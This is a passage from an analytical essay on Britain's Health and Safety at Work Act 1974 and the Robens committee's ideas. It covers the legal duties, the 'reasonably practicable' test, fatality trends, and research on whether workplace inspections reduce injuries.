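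The committee also wanted company directors to publish accident figures in their annual reports, and believed few things were more likely to get a chairman's attention. Section 79 of the Act gave ministers the power to require this, but they never used it, and Parliament repealed the section in 1985. As a result, one of the recommendations aimed most directly at indifference in the boardroom was never properly tested.

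### One machine under both laws

A milling machine, which shapes metal with a rotating cutter, illustrates the difference between the old law and the new. Section 14 of the Factories Act 1961 required firms to fence dangerous machine parts unless their position or construction already made them as safe as a fence would. If the work made a fixed guard impossible, the firm could use a device that automatically kept the operator away from the part.

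| Danger | Section 14 of the 1961 Act | Section 2 of the 1974 Act |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's hand touches the cutter | The firm must fence the cutter securely, whatever the cost | The firm must prevent this so far as is reasonably practicable |
| The cutter throws out pieces of metal | No duty to stop them | The firm must fit a screen, slow the cutter or change the process, if reasonably practicable |
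| Somebody turns the cutter slowly to clean it | The guard may be off | The firm must arrange a safe way of cleaning, so far as is reasonably practicable |
| A new operator does not know the dangers | Outside this section | The firm must provide the training and supervision needed to keep him safe, so far as is reasonably practicable |

The old duty produced fine distinctions. In June 1971, three appeal judges in *Sarwar v. Simmons & Hawker Ltd* (1972) had to consider whether a tool for adjusting a lathe was part of the machine. Under section 2 of the 1974 Act the answer hardly matters, because the employer has to deal with the danger either way.

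But the new duty is weaker on the first danger in the table, because the employer can argue that a precaution would cost too much. He couldn't argue this under section 14. In *John Summers & Sons v Frost* (1955), the House of Lords applied the fencing duty to a grinding wheel even though a fully fenced wheel would have been useless for grinding. An injured worker could also sue for a breach of section 14, while section 47 of the new Act barred him from suing for a breach of the general duties, though he could still sue for negligence.

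Parliament kept section 14 in force into the 1990s, so employers and inspectors did not have to choose between the two laws straight away. Some people also wanted more specific rules despite the new duty. Hansard records that in January 1977 the MP Greville Janner asked for regulations on the fencing of materials that are dangerous while they move in a machine. The minister, John Grant, replied that the Commission would consider the need for them in its review of the existing law.

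### What is reasonably practicable

How much section 2 requires depends on the words "reasonably practicable", whose standard meaning comes from a case about a timberman killed when an unsupported roadway wall collapsed at Marine Colliery, a Welsh coal mine. The mine's owner was the National Coal Board, which Robens would later chair. CASCAIDr's summary of *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains that the Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. The owner was liable for a breach unless it proved that preventing the breach was not reasonably practicable.

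In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, decided by the Court of Appeal in 1949, Lord Justice Asquith said that the mine owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". A precaution was not reasonably practicable if the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Board could not rely on the cost of shoring up every roadway, because only some needed it. According to an encyclopaedia article on the case, the Board had never compared the risk with the sacrifice.

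The test therefore favours safety. If a precaution costs somewhat more than it is worth, the employer must still take it. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* expresses this as a ratio, in which an employer may refuse a measure only if:

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

The factor is above 1 and rises with the seriousness and frequency of the harm. The law does not fix its value, and HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* acknowledges that the agency's guidelines do not define "gross". (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable".) Extreme cases are easy to judge. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* says that spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

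Most decisions fall between these extremes. Suppose, using invented figures, that the milling machine has a 1 in 200 chance each year of causing a serious hand injury, and that a better guard would remove four-fifths of this risk for ten years. The guard would prevent 0.005 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.04 injuries on average. If preventing one such injury is worth £300,000, the benefit is £12,000. An employer who only compared costs with benefits would refuse to pay more than that. With a disproportion factor of 3, the employer would have to pay up to £36,000, and so must buy a guard that costs £20,000 but may refuse one that costs £60,000.

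The result depends heavily on the estimate of risk. If the employer puts the yearly chance of injury at 1 in 500, the benefit falls to £4,800 and the limit to £14,400, so he need not buy the £20,000 guard. The committee had blamed some of the apathy on the rarity of serious accidents. Because they are so rare, hardly any manager could tell from experience which estimate was right.

Section 40 of the Act deals with part of this problem by placing the burden of proof on the employer. An employer on trial for failing to do what was reasonably practicable must prove that he could not reasonably have done more. Elliott and Appleby note in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* that *Edwards* was a civil claim for an injury and came long before the Act. Section 40 brought a similar burden into criminal law, where the prosecution normally has to prove its case.

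Some MPs thought it unfair that employers had to prove they had done enough. In February 1975, according to Hansard, Mr Skeet asked the government to move the burden of proof to the prosecution. Harold Walker, the junior employment minister, refused because employers would already have had to consider what precautions were practicable as part of their duty. An employer who had never thought about the danger would struggle to prove that he had done enough, much as the Coal Board had. To that extent the law penalises apathy, but only if somebody brings a case.

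### Notices and prosecutions

The Act gave inspectors the quicker powers the committee had wanted. Under section 21, an inspector can issue an improvement notice, which orders an employer to correct a breach by a set date. Under section 22, an inspector can issue a prohibition notice, which stops an activity that threatens serious injury, at once if necessary. The employer can appeal to an industrial tribunal. An inspector who finds metal flying from the milling machine can therefore order the firm to deal with it under the general duty, without finding a regulation about flying metal or going to court first.

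The Act went further than the committee had proposed. Under the committee's scheme, if a firm ignored a prohibition notice, the inspector would have asked a court for an order, and only a breach of that order could have led to prison. Section 33 of the Act makes it a crime to disobey the notice itself. Myers therefore thinks the committee's description of the sanctions as "administrative" is misleading.

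Inspectors had rarely asked a court for an order under the old law, but the number of notices under the new Act grew into the thousands, and employers appealed against only a small percentage. Myers calls the notices very effective, but he is assessing his own former employer, and the number of notices does not show whether they prevented accidents. Still, inspectors readily used a legal power when it was quick and cheap, so some of the earlier weakness in enforcement came from the procedure and had little to do with employers' attitudes.

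Parliament also departed from the report on prosecution. The committee had wanted to reserve prosecution for flagrant, wilful or reckless offences. Section 33 makes any breach of the general duties a crime, including a careless breach that hurts nobody, and the Crown Court can impose an unlimited fine. The committee had proposed a policy on when to prosecute, not a definition of the crime, and the Act left inspectors free to follow such a policy. But a careless firm could no longer assume it was safe from prosecution, because an inspector could change his mind.

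Self-regulation under the 1974 Act gave employers more freedom to choose their methods, but they also faced a wider criminal duty, stronger powers of inspection and the burden of proving their own defence. If employers took safety more seriously after 1974, it would be hard to say whether the cause was this freedom or the threat of prosecution.

### Safety representatives

The committee wanted workers as well as managers to take part in self-regulation, and its best example came from mining. Coal miners had held a legal right to appoint their own inspectors since 1872. In 1970 these representatives made over 5,500 inspections, and the committee found that they, the managers and the state's inspectors cooperated closely.

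The committee chose a looser rule for industry in general. The TUC wanted to require employers to accept safety representatives and committees whenever unions asked for them, while the CBI wanted to keep such arrangements voluntary. The committee recommended that every employer have a duty to consult his workers or their representatives, but left the form of consultation open. It admitted that inspectors could hardly enforce this duty strictly, because inadequate consultation would be hard to prove.

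The Act was closer than the report to what the TUC wanted. Section 2 allowed ministers to make regulations under which recognised unions could appoint safety representatives, and required employers to consult them. It also allowed for representatives elected by the workforce, but Parliament repealed that option in 1975. Regulations made in 1977 gave the union representatives power to investigate hazards, inspect the workplace and require the employer to set up a safety committee.

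Workers in unionised firms therefore gained more than the committee had proposed, while workers elsewhere gained less. Firms without unions had no equivalent rules until 1996. Until then, the rules left out many of the workplaces where a self-regulating employer was least likely to face organised opposition.

### How the detail came back

The committee had called its preference for codes over regulations "quite central to the philosophy of this report", but this part of the design worked least well. Section 16 allowed the Commission to approve codes of practice. Under section 17 a court can use them as evidence, and an employer who has not followed a relevant code must show that he met the legal requirement in another way. But Myers finds that the Commission issued codes to support regulations rather than to replace them. Codes were also slow to write and amend, so the HSE came to rely more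 on ordinary guidance.

Repealing the old law also took a long time. The Commission thought working through the old law statute by statute would repeat the piecemeal approach it had been set up to end, so it dealt with current problems first and removed old provisions as it went. It also added new regulations on lead in 1980, asbestos in 1987 and hazardous substances in 1988. The 1988 regulations explicitly required employers to assess the risks.

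European law then made risk assessment a general duty. A 1989 directive set common duties for employers across the European Community, and Britain implemented it through the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1992. These required every employer to assess the risks to workers and to others affected by the business, and larger firms had to write down the main findings. Myers argues that the regulations mostly restated what the 1974 Act already required or implied. That seems right, since an employer can hardly decide what is reasonably practicable without estimating the risk. But once an assessment is written down, inspectors can check it and firms can copy it. The HSE had already seen the danger of copying in template policies.

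Other European rules were more prescriptive than the committee would have liked. Shropshire Council's *Machine safety*, a page of legal advice, describes how the old duty to fence machinery gave way to a longer list of laws. It names the 1974 Act and regulations of 1992 on supplying machinery, of 1998 on using work equipment and of 1999 on managing safety, and describes the last two as much more specific. The owner of the milling machine now has several sets of regulations to read as well as a general duty.

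A government review of all existing regulations in 1992 and 1993 found very wide support for the framework of the 1974 Act but described the law as "still too voluminous, complicated and fragmented". The committee had made much the same complaint twenty years earlier. This suggests that officials' habits were not the only reason the rules became so detailed. Some firms want to be told what to do, governments respond to particular dangers, and countries that trade with each other want common standards.

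The committee itself intended some of the detailed outside control of the worst hazards. It warned that too much licensing might encourage people to think the licensing authority was responsible for safety, but still recommended licences for especially dangerous sites and work. On 1 June 1974 an explosion at the Nypro chemical plant at Flixborough killed 28 people. Over the following decade an advisory committee developed a system that required operators of major hazard sites to submit safety reports for the regulator to assess, and regulators later applied a similar approach to offshore oil through safety cases. The Robens committee's warning about responsibility applies to such systems as much as to routine inspection, but officials evidently thought relying on the operator was the greater risk where one failure could kill dozens of people.

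In 2011 the government asked Ragnar Löfstedt, a professor of risk management at King's College London, to review the accumulated regulations. In *Reclaiming Health and Safety for All* he found no case for radically changing the law. He thought the greater problem was how people interpreted and applied it, with some firms doing more than it required. He recommended merging many of the regulations and exempting self-employed people whose work posed no risk to others. The coalition government made such an exemption. Myers says it changed little because these people had no duty in the first place. However, section 3 as originally enacted required the self-employed to protect themselves as well as others.

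Australia and Canada adopted much of the same approach. Most Australian states replaced their factory laws with broad duties during the 1970s and 1980s, including New South Wales in 1983 and Victoria in 1985. A model law that most Australian jurisdictions brought into force from 2012 keeps the test of reasonable practicability but makes the prosecution prove the breach. In Canada, James Ham's royal commission on mine safety recommended an "internal responsibility system" in 1976, in which managers and workers deal with hazards together and the state checks that they do. Ontario wrote joint committees and the right to refuse unsafe work into law in 1978. The Canadian approach was partly its own, since Saskatchewan had required joint safety committees in 1972, two years before the British Act.

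## Accident figures before and after the 1974 Act

Far fewer people in Britain die in accidents at work now than when Parliament passed the 1974 Act. HSE counted 651 deaths in 1974, 440 in 1980, 292 in 2000/01 and 147 in 2009/10, according to Statista's copy of its series, *Number of fatal injuries to workers in Great Britain* (2023). HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) gives a provisional count of 126 for the year to March 2026, the lowest outside the pandemic years. That is 0.37 deaths per 100,000 workers. The rate in 1981 was 2.1, according to HSE figures quoted in Hill's *The Industrial Fatality in Post-Robens Britain, 1974* (2023).

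Supporters of the Robens model often treat this fall as proof that it worked. On the Act's fortieth anniversary, HSE said the drop in injuries showed the Act's impact, according to the trade magazine HVP (*Fatality figures at record low after 40 years*). *How Robens super-charged the safety system* (Safety Management, 2022) came closer to the committee's own argument. It claimed that the new system brought "fewer fines, but less complacency" because employers no longer waited for an inspector to visit before they acted.

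Some of these claims need correcting before anyone builds on them. HSE put the fall in deaths at 85 per cent, from more than 650 to 133, but those two numbers give 80 per cent. The higher figure may refer to employees alone, since the 1974 count left out the self-employed and the 2014 count included them. Reported injuries fell from 336,701 to 78,222 over the same forty years, but in 2012 the government stopped requiring reports of injuries that kept somebody off work for only four to seven days. Safety Management also claimed that deaths "kept rising" before the Act. In fact they fell by about a third in the ten years to 1970, according to Alan Spence (2022), a former chief statistician of HSE, in *What difference did Robens make?*

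### The trend on either side of the Act

Deaths were already falling before the Act, so only a faster fall could be credited to it. Spence calculates that the death rate fell by 3.5 per cent a year between 1961 and 1970, and by 4.8 per cent a year between 1974 and 2019/20, or 88 per cent over the whole later period. Had the earlier trend continued for those 45 years, the rate would have fallen by 80 per cent, about nine-tenths of the actual improvement. Still, about two-thirds more workers would have been dying each year by 2019/20 on that trend.

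This calculation depends heavily on the baseline. If progress had stopped, as the committee feared, the Act deserves much more of the credit. The death rate in factories fell by only about 2 per cent a year between the 1900s and the 1960s, so using a longer baseline than Spence's also makes the period after 1974 look better.

Deaths fell especially fast straight after the Act, by about 6 per cent a year between 1974 and 1980. This is good evidence for the Act, but it fits badly with the committee's view that the mass of law kept employers apathetic. Parliament had kept the old fencing rules in force while adding general duties and giving inspectors new powers to issue notices, so safety improved quickly while the mass of law was still growing.

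An official table can make the break around 1974 look even sharper. Hansard's *Industrial accidents* gives an average of 939 employee deaths a year for 1963–72 and 588 for 1973–82, a drop of 37 per cent. But HSE's own counts for 1974 to 1982 add up to 4,827, so an average of 588 would require at least 1,053 deaths in 1973, over 60 per cent more than in 1974. Much more likely, the two series cover different kinds of death. Comparing Hansard's 939 with HSE's 651 for 1974 would therefore show a steep fall that probably never happened.

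Other countries provide a second baseline. Over periods starting between 1974 and 1985, the death rate fell by 4.4 per cent a year in France, 4.5 in Spain, 4.6 in Canada, 4.7 in Poland and 4.2 in Japan, all close to Britain's 4.8. It fell by 7.2 per cent a year in Germany from 1990, but by only 1.1 in the United States from 1992. Spence did not examine these countries' laws but assumes that none had a system like Britain's. Canada's system was in some ways similar. Poland had a communist government until 1989, yet its death rate fell about as fast as Britain's.

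Britain compares better on non-fatal injuries, which fell by 4.0 per cent a year from 1986/87, against 3.0 per cent in the United States, 2.4 in France and 2.0 in Spain, though Germany again did better. Spence concludes that the Robens system caused part of the improvement in safety, especially for non-fatal injuries. That may be right, but non-fatal injuries are the most poorly recorded.

HSE (2026) emphasises the level of safety Britain has reached, calling the country one of the safest places in the world to work. This claim has some support, since in 2018 the United Kingdom's death rate, adjusted for differences in industry, was about half the European Union average. But the Robens committee's tables already showed Britain comparing well with other countries, so at least some of this lead predates the Act.

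### Jobs that moved out of mines and factories

In the late 1960s about 150 people a year died in British mines and quarries, roughly as many as died each year at work across the whole economy in the late 2010s. Most of those jobs have since gone, and closing pits can lower a country's rate of workplace deaths even if the remaining pits are no safer.

One can estimate how much this matters by calculating what the death rate would have been if the share of workers in each industry had stayed the same. The table combines Spence's employment shares with the HSE death rates that Hill quotes. There is no separate rate for mining or for utilities such as gas and water, so the calculation uses the agriculture rate for mining and the manufacturing rate for utilities.

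| Sector | Share of jobs in 1974 | Recent share of jobs | Deaths per 100,000 in 1981 | Deaths per 100,000 in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture and mining | 3.4% | 1.3% | 9.5 | 8.84 |
| Manufacturing and utilities | 28.4% | 8.6% | 2.0 | 0.62 |
| Construction | 7.4% | 6.5% | 7.9 | 1.63 |
| Services | 60.8% | 83.6% | 0.8 | 0.20 |

Multiplying each sector's share of jobs by its death rate, and adding up the results, gives the rate for the whole economy. With the jobs of 1974 and the death rates of 1981, this is:

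(0.034 × 9.5) + (0.284 × 2.0) + (0.074 × 7.9) + (0.608 × 0.8) = 1.96

With recent jobs and the death rates of 2014, it is 0.44. Both results are close to the official rates of 2.1 and 0.46, so the approximations do not seem to distort the totals much. The figure of interest combines the old jobs with the new death rates:

(0.034 × 8.84) + (0.284 × 0.62) + (0.074 × 1.63) + (0.608 × 0.20) = 0.72

If the mix of jobs had never changed, the death rate would have fallen from 1.96 to 0.72, or by 63 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for the actual mix. Holding death rates within sectors at their 1981 levels and changing only the mix of jobs gives a fall from 1.96 to 1.48. Depending on the method, the movement of jobs between sectors explains 18 to 32 per cent of the total fall. Most of the improvement therefore happened within sectors, and factories and building sites became less deadly.

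A breakdown by sector probably understates the effect of changing jobs, because the sectors are so broad. If a manufacturer closes its foundry and hires designers, all its staff still count as manufacturing workers. Spence describes a 2005 study for HSE in which the Warwick Institute for Employment Research looked at occupations instead. Reported rates of major injuries, and of injuries causing more than three days' absence, fell by about a third between 1986 and 2003. Changes in occupation alone would have cut them by about 20 per cent, which is some 60 per cent of the fall. The study did not cover deaths, but it suggests that, with a finer breakdown, less of the improvement could be attributed to the law.

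Agriculture is the outlier in the table, as its death rate fell by only 7 per cent while construction's fell by 79 per cent under the same Act. A single year's figure for a small industry can mislead, but over the five years to March 2026 the rate in agriculture, forestry and fishing was still 21 times the average for all industries, according to HSE.

Part of the reason may be that so many farmers work for themselves. Across the economy, self-employed people died at about three times the rate of employees over those five years. They tend to do more dangerous work, but their rate was generally higher within each main industry too. This fits poorly with the idea that people take more care when they don't rely on inspectors, since people who work alone presumably see inspectors less often than almost anyone. But they also have no manager to supervise them and no safety representative to complain,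 and either absence could matter more than their attitude to the state.

### Changes in who and what the figures covered

The 5 to 8 million people whom the Act newly covered could distort the trend in either direction. New reports from schools and hospitals would add deaths to the count and hide some of the improvement. But a rate calculated only for people covered by the law would fall, because most of the newcomers had fairly safe jobs. Spence avoids the second problem by calculating the rate for all employees. If the Act made the newly covered workers safer, it did so by giving them legal protection they had lacked, so their improvement would be little evidence that there had been too much law.

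Changes in the reporting rules distorted the figures for non-fatal injuries far more. Hansard's *Employment accident statistics* records 4,200 injuries to employees in agriculture, forestry and fishing in 1980 and 8,172 in 1981, when new reporting rules came in. Even under settled rules, employers failed to report many injuries, so HSE later paid for questions in the Labour Force Survey, which asks people at home whether they have been hurt at work. The two sources can show opposite trends. Between 1989/90 and 1995/96 the injury rate in distribution and repair fell by 29 per cent in the survey but rose by 17 per cent in employers' reports.

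The most worrying figures of the period, which came from manufacturing in the early 1980s, are hard to interpret. The 1981 rules created a category of "major injury", defined by a list of serious injuries. Hansard's *Accident statistics* shows that the rate of these injuries in firms making metal goods, machinery and vehicles rose by 35 per cent, from 56.0 per 100,000 employees in 1981 to 75.8 in 1985. In other light manufacturing it rose by 40 per cent. Both rates jumped again in 1986–87, but by then the government had changed the definition. The earlier rise took place under a single definition, seven to eleven years after the passage of the Act, which was meant to make employers take charge of safety.

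Employers may simply have learned to use the new category. An employer who did not know in 1981 that he had to report a certain kind of fracture might have known by 1985. Deaths, which are much harder to leave unreported, did not surge in the same way, staying between 471 and 520 a year from 1981 to 1985.

Another possible explanation is economic. The Warwick researchers found that major injuries become more common when business picks up, apparently because firms take on new workers who do not yet know the job. Manufacturing was coming out of a deep recession in these years. Injury rates also depended on who was at work. In the energy and water industries, the major injury rate fell from 173.1 in 1983 to 92.7 in 1984, when most coal miners were on strike for much of the year, and then rose again to 173.7.

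The third explanation is that self-regulation had weakened. The Act relied on union safety representatives to press employers on safety, and from 1979 Margaret Thatcher's government set out to reduce union power. Workers who feared for their jobs may also have been slower to complain about a missing machine guard. Sandra Dawson and colleagues, who studied the Act's first years in *Safety at Work: The Limits of Self-Regulation* (1988), were sceptical of self-regulation. If this explanation is right, employers had been responding to pressure from their workers, and freeing them from detailed rules had not been enough to keep them interested in safety.

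All three explanations could be true at once, and the published rates are not enough to work out how much each contributed to the rise. The rates do show that deaths fell over a long period while other measures did not all improve steadily.

### Fewer visits from inspectors

In 2010 the criminologists Steve Tombs and David Whyte pointed to a decline in inspections and prosecutions by HSE. Their work is part of a wider literature on the political reaction against regulation. *The Changing Legitimacy of Health and Safety, 1960-2015* traces this reaction to the late 1970s and links it to regulators' loss of capacity. As prime minister, David Cameron promised to make 2012 the year Britain killed off "the health and safety culture for good".

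A fall in inspections looks like a natural test of the committee's argument. If employers neglected safety because they relied on inspectors, accidents should have stayed level or fallen with fewer visits, whereas they should have risen if inspectors had been making employers take care.

The earlier figures favour the committee. An average of 254 workers a year died in the three years from 1999/00, and 186 in the three years from 2007/08, a fall of 27 per cent. This continued fall needs explaining if routine inspection prevents a great many deaths. Spence finds that the death rate was broadly flat after about 2009/10, and that improvement in several other measures slowed at around the same time. HSE's latest modelling indicates that the death rate has still been falling recently, but more slowly. Even so, annual deaths fell only from 147 to 126 in sixteen years.

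Critics could attribute this slowdown to weak enforcement, but they would face the same difficulty as the committee's defenders. The year 2009/10 came at the end of a recession, when injuries tend to be low, so progress measured from that year is likely to look smaller. Progress also becomes harder once firms have dealt with the dangers that are more obvious and cheaper to fix, whatever the inspectors do.

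The test has more basic problems too. Most workplaces could expect a general visit only once in four years, so many managers would hardly have noticed a reduction. Inspectors could also have dropped the least useful visits, or needed fewer because so many dangerous factories had closed. And the committee had blamed the mass of rules as well as the inspectors. Hill cites a later book in which Tombs and Whyte argue that privatisation and deregulation produced immensely complex new systems of regulation. If so, visits became rarer but the law became no simpler, so the test covers only half of the committee's remedy.

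Not all supporters of the Robens model want fewer inspections. Lawrence Waterman of the British Safety Council told Safety Management that the system was very well designed but that the government had starved the regulator of resources. David Eves, who became a factory inspector in 1964, recalled in the same article that after 1974 more and more large companies invited inspectors to explain the new duties to their managers. His account is some of the better evidence that the Act made managers take an interest in safety, though it is one man's memory of large firms. It also suggests that employers who take an interest may want more contact with inspectors.

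Recent critics think the problem goes beyond the number of visits. *Work and Health: 50 Years of Regulatory Failure* argues that British regulation has hardly changed since 1974, that it still fails to meet workers' needs, and that the underlying cause is the state's unwillingness to protect them properly. Brodie, who reviewed the book for the *Industrial Law Journal* in 2025, finds this convincing, although he remarks that it would be surprising if a fifty-year-old system needed no reform.

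The critics have a strong point about illness, which fatal accident figures leave out. HSE estimates that past exposure to dust and chemicals at work causes about 13,000 deaths a year from lung disease and cancer, roughly a hundred times the number of fatal accidents. Many of these people breathed in asbestos or other dust decades ago, so their deaths are weak evidence of how employers behave now. Self-reported stress, depression or anxiety caused by work rose by 131 per cent between 1990 and 2019/20, but people have also become more willing to report it. Spence concludes that the Robens system's overall effect on health cannot be judged from the data.

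Nobody recorded how apathetic employers were in 1974 or since, so even a perfect count of deaths and illnesses could not show whether the committee's explanation was right. It is easier to find out whether an inspector's visit makes a workplace safer or more careless, but that requires comparing inspected workplaces with similar uninspected ones, and national totals combine the two.

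## Studies that measure what inspections do to injuries

The Robens committee believed that employers leave safety to the inspector. If so, a visit should make a firm less careful, and its injuries should rise or at least not fall. Researchers have tested this mostly in the United States. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the 1970 Act there, and its state counterparts can fine a firm without first taking it to court, which British factory inspectors could not do.

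### Random inspections in California

Comparing inspected workplaces with others can make inspections look either less or more effective than they are. Inspectors often go where somebody has just been hurt or has complained, so the places they visit already have more injuries. But an injury rate that has suddenly jumped usually drops back by itself, and an inspector who arrives just after the jump will seem to have caused the drop. Selecting workplaces by lottery removes both problems, because the selection doesn't depend on how dangerous a workplace is.

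Between 1996 and 2006, California's inspectorate, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 firms that were eligible for a random inspection but did not get one. All were single-site firms with at least ten employees. Each inspected firm was matched with a control firm in the same industry and region, and if several qualified, the researchers chose the one closest in size. They then compared changes in injuries over time. In a hypothetical example, if injuries fell from 100 to 80 at the inspected firms and from 100 to 88 at the controls, the estimated effect of inspections would be 8 fewer injuries.

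The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, which cover treatment and lost wages, rather than from the injury logs that OSHA makes firms keep. Levine (2012) explained why in testimony to Congress. Inspectors often find logs incomplete and order firms to record more, so a visit can raise the number of recorded injuries even when the work has become no more dangerous. Reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled in the late 1980s after OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records.

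Injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the controls, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. Both estimates are imprecise. The paper's 95 per cent confidence intervals appear to be on a logarithmic scale; if so, they convert to falls of roughly 2 to 16 per cent in injuries and 8 to 40 per cent in costs. The researchers also found evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period they studied.

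These firms did not cut their injuries by shrinking. Their employment grew by 2.7 per cent relative to the controls, payroll by 0.5 per cent and sales by 0.2 per cent, though none of these differences was statistically significant. By 2006, 4.4 per cent of the inspected firms had closed or disappeared from the records, against 5.6 per cent of the controls. The estimate for sales is too imprecise to rule out a loss of 8 per cent, so the paper supports "no detectable job loss" better than the claim that inspections cost firms nothing.

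Levine estimated that each inspection saved employers and their insurers a total of $98,000 to $197,000 over five years. Compensation costs averaged $25,253 a year per firm, so a 26 per cent reduction over that period would save about $33,000. The rest of the estimate relies on an insurer's survey of executives, which suggested that each dollar of compensation costs brings another $2 to $5 in lost production, retraining and similar costs. That multiplier is uncertain, and Levine did not subtract what the firms spent on repairs. But if the saving was anywhere near that size, many firms had been neglecting precautions that would have paid for themselves. That looks much like the apathy the committee described, and inspections reduced it.

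Levine told Congress that the study was a randomised controlled trial, the "gold standard" of evidence. The U.S. Department of Labor, in a review, rated the causal evidence as "moderate". The researchers never had the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its random sample, so they built the comparison group by matching. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited, and a firm they passed over could have ended up among the controls. But the two groups had similar injury rates and trends before the inspections, so the department was confident that inspections caused at least part of the fall in injuries.

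### A larger lottery with a smaller effect

The same three researchers later studied inspections assigned by a true lottery. OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme sends inspectors to workplaces with two to four times the national injury rate, and for many of these workplaces a random draw decides whether they get a visit in a given year. The researchers followed 13,251 workplaces that entered the draw between 2001 and 2010, mostly factories, warehouses, transport firms and nursing homes. The American foundation Arnold Ventures paid for the trial and has published a summary of it.

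Workplaces that the lottery picked had 3 per cent fewer injuries involving days off work over the year of the inspection and the three years after it. The p-value was 0.07, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7 times in 100. Arnold Ventures called the result highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence. The researchers found no significant effect on sales, jobs or business survival.

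The 3 per cent figure is lower than the 9.4 per cent some might have expected, but it probably understates the effect of an inspection. Inspectors visited only about 80 per cent of the workplaces the lottery picked, and within three years they had also visited 24 per cent of those it had not picked. Dividing 3 per cent by the 56-point gap between those shares gives an effect of roughly 5 per cent for each workplace inspected. The trial also relied on OSHA's own injury data, and workplaces may have recorded injuries more fully after an inspection, which would hide some of the improvement.

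The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), puts the effect at 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, or 9 per cent. This is close to the Californian result. But the researchers registered the analysis that produced the 3 per cent figure before they ran it, which guards against choosing the method that gives the most impressive result. The lower figure therefore deserves at least as much weight.

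Either figure counts against the idea that a visit makes a firm careless. The 95 per cent interval for the lottery result, calculated from the p-value, runs from a fall of about 6 per cent to a rise of less than half a per cent. Inspections may have done nothing for these workplaces, but the interval all but rules out appreciable harm. Inspections were also cheap, at about $3,400 each. OSHA spent about $1,400 for every serious injury prevented if one uses the published paper's estimate of 2.4 injuries per inspection, or $4,300 if one uses the 0.8 in the foundation's summary.

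These studies measure a net effect, so their results could still hide some reliance on inspectors. An inspector might get ten hazards fixed while the manager stops looking for two others. The lotteries show that the repairs at least make up for any such loss, but they don't rule it out.

### Penalties and paperwork

The committee wanted inspectors to spend most of their time advising firms and to prosecute only the worst offenders. If advice is what prevents injuries, a visit should reduce them whether or not it ends in a penalty.

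Haviland and colleagues studied manufacturers in Pennsylvania between 1998 and 2005. According to a summary by the law firm Shollenberger Januzzi & Wolfe (2012), yearly injury rates fell by 19 to 24 per cent after an inspection, and inspections that came with penalties had the strongest effect. Factories with more than 250 employees did not improve. After two years injury rates had generally returned to their old level, which one of the researchers thought might be due to new equipment, new processes or old habits.

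Inspectors did not choose at random which firms to fine. A fined firm usually has more problems to fix, so its injury rate may have been about to fall anyway. The estimate of 19 to 24 per cent is therefore less reliable than the smaller figures from California and the federal trial. The return to old habits would have interested the committee, since it suggests that some firms acted because of the inspector and stopped as the memory of the visit faded. But their injury rates only returned to where they had been before the visit, whereas a firm that had learned to rely on inspectors should have ended up with a higher rate.

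*Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) covers 37 publications from Europe and North America. In the studies it cites, only high penalties made enforcement more effective, and inspections that ended in a formal order had more effect than those without one. These findings fit the British experience before 1974, when fines were small and court orders rare.

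The same review contains some support for advice. Two studies found that firms adopted more safety measures when inspectors followed the visit with a consultation for managers. In an American study of deaths at work, states with more inspections and consultations had lower death rates, but states with higher average penalties did not. Advice seems to work well as a supplement to enforcement, though none of these studies shows that it can replace enforcement.

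A study in California also tested something close to the committee's central idea. The state requires every employer to run a programme for finding and removing its own hazards, and inspectors must check for the programme at every visit. John Mendeloff and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, studied what happened when inspectors cited firms for breaking this rule. Mendeloff told Medical Xpress (2012) that the effects were "real, but not very large", mainly because inspectors often read the employer's written document and went no further.

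In about a fifth of inspections, inspectors cited the firm only for having no written programme, which carries a fine of $150. In about 5 per cent, they went further and found that the firm had failed to train workers, deal with hazards or investigate injuries. Injuries at those firms fell by more than 20 per cent over the next two years. Mendeloff told Insurance Journal (2012) that injuries fell when inspectors cited these specific failings, not when they cited only the lack of a written programme.

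Again, the firms were not chosen at random, and those with serious failings had the most room to improve. But the finding supports the committee's wish for in-depth safety audits in place of brief routine visits. It also complicates the case for self-regulation, because firms' duty to manage their own risks had little effect until an outsider checked whether they were doing so.

### Publicity about other firms

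The lotteries cannot show how inspections affect firms that are never visited. Matthew Johnson, one of the three researchers, studied some of these firms in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020). In 2009 OSHA began issuing a press release whenever a firm's violations led to a fine of at least $40,000. The agency sent the releases to local media and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*. Firms fined just above such a cutoff tend to be much like those fined just below it, except that only those above it get the publicity. Johnson used the cutoff to estimate how the publicity affected other firms.

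A press release led other workplaces to comply much better with the rules and have fewer injuries. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single release. The building magazine JLC reports that the improvement at other facilities was 73 per cent, larger than if OSHA had inspected each nearby facility directly.

In a 2017 draft of the paper, Johnson separated the effect of shaming on the named firm ("specific deterrence") from its effect on firms that want to avoid being named next ("general deterrence"). Managers in the study responded to publicity about other firms by fixing problems in their own workplaces. On the committee's theory, reading that inspectors had caught a competitor might instead have reassured them that the state was taking care of safety.

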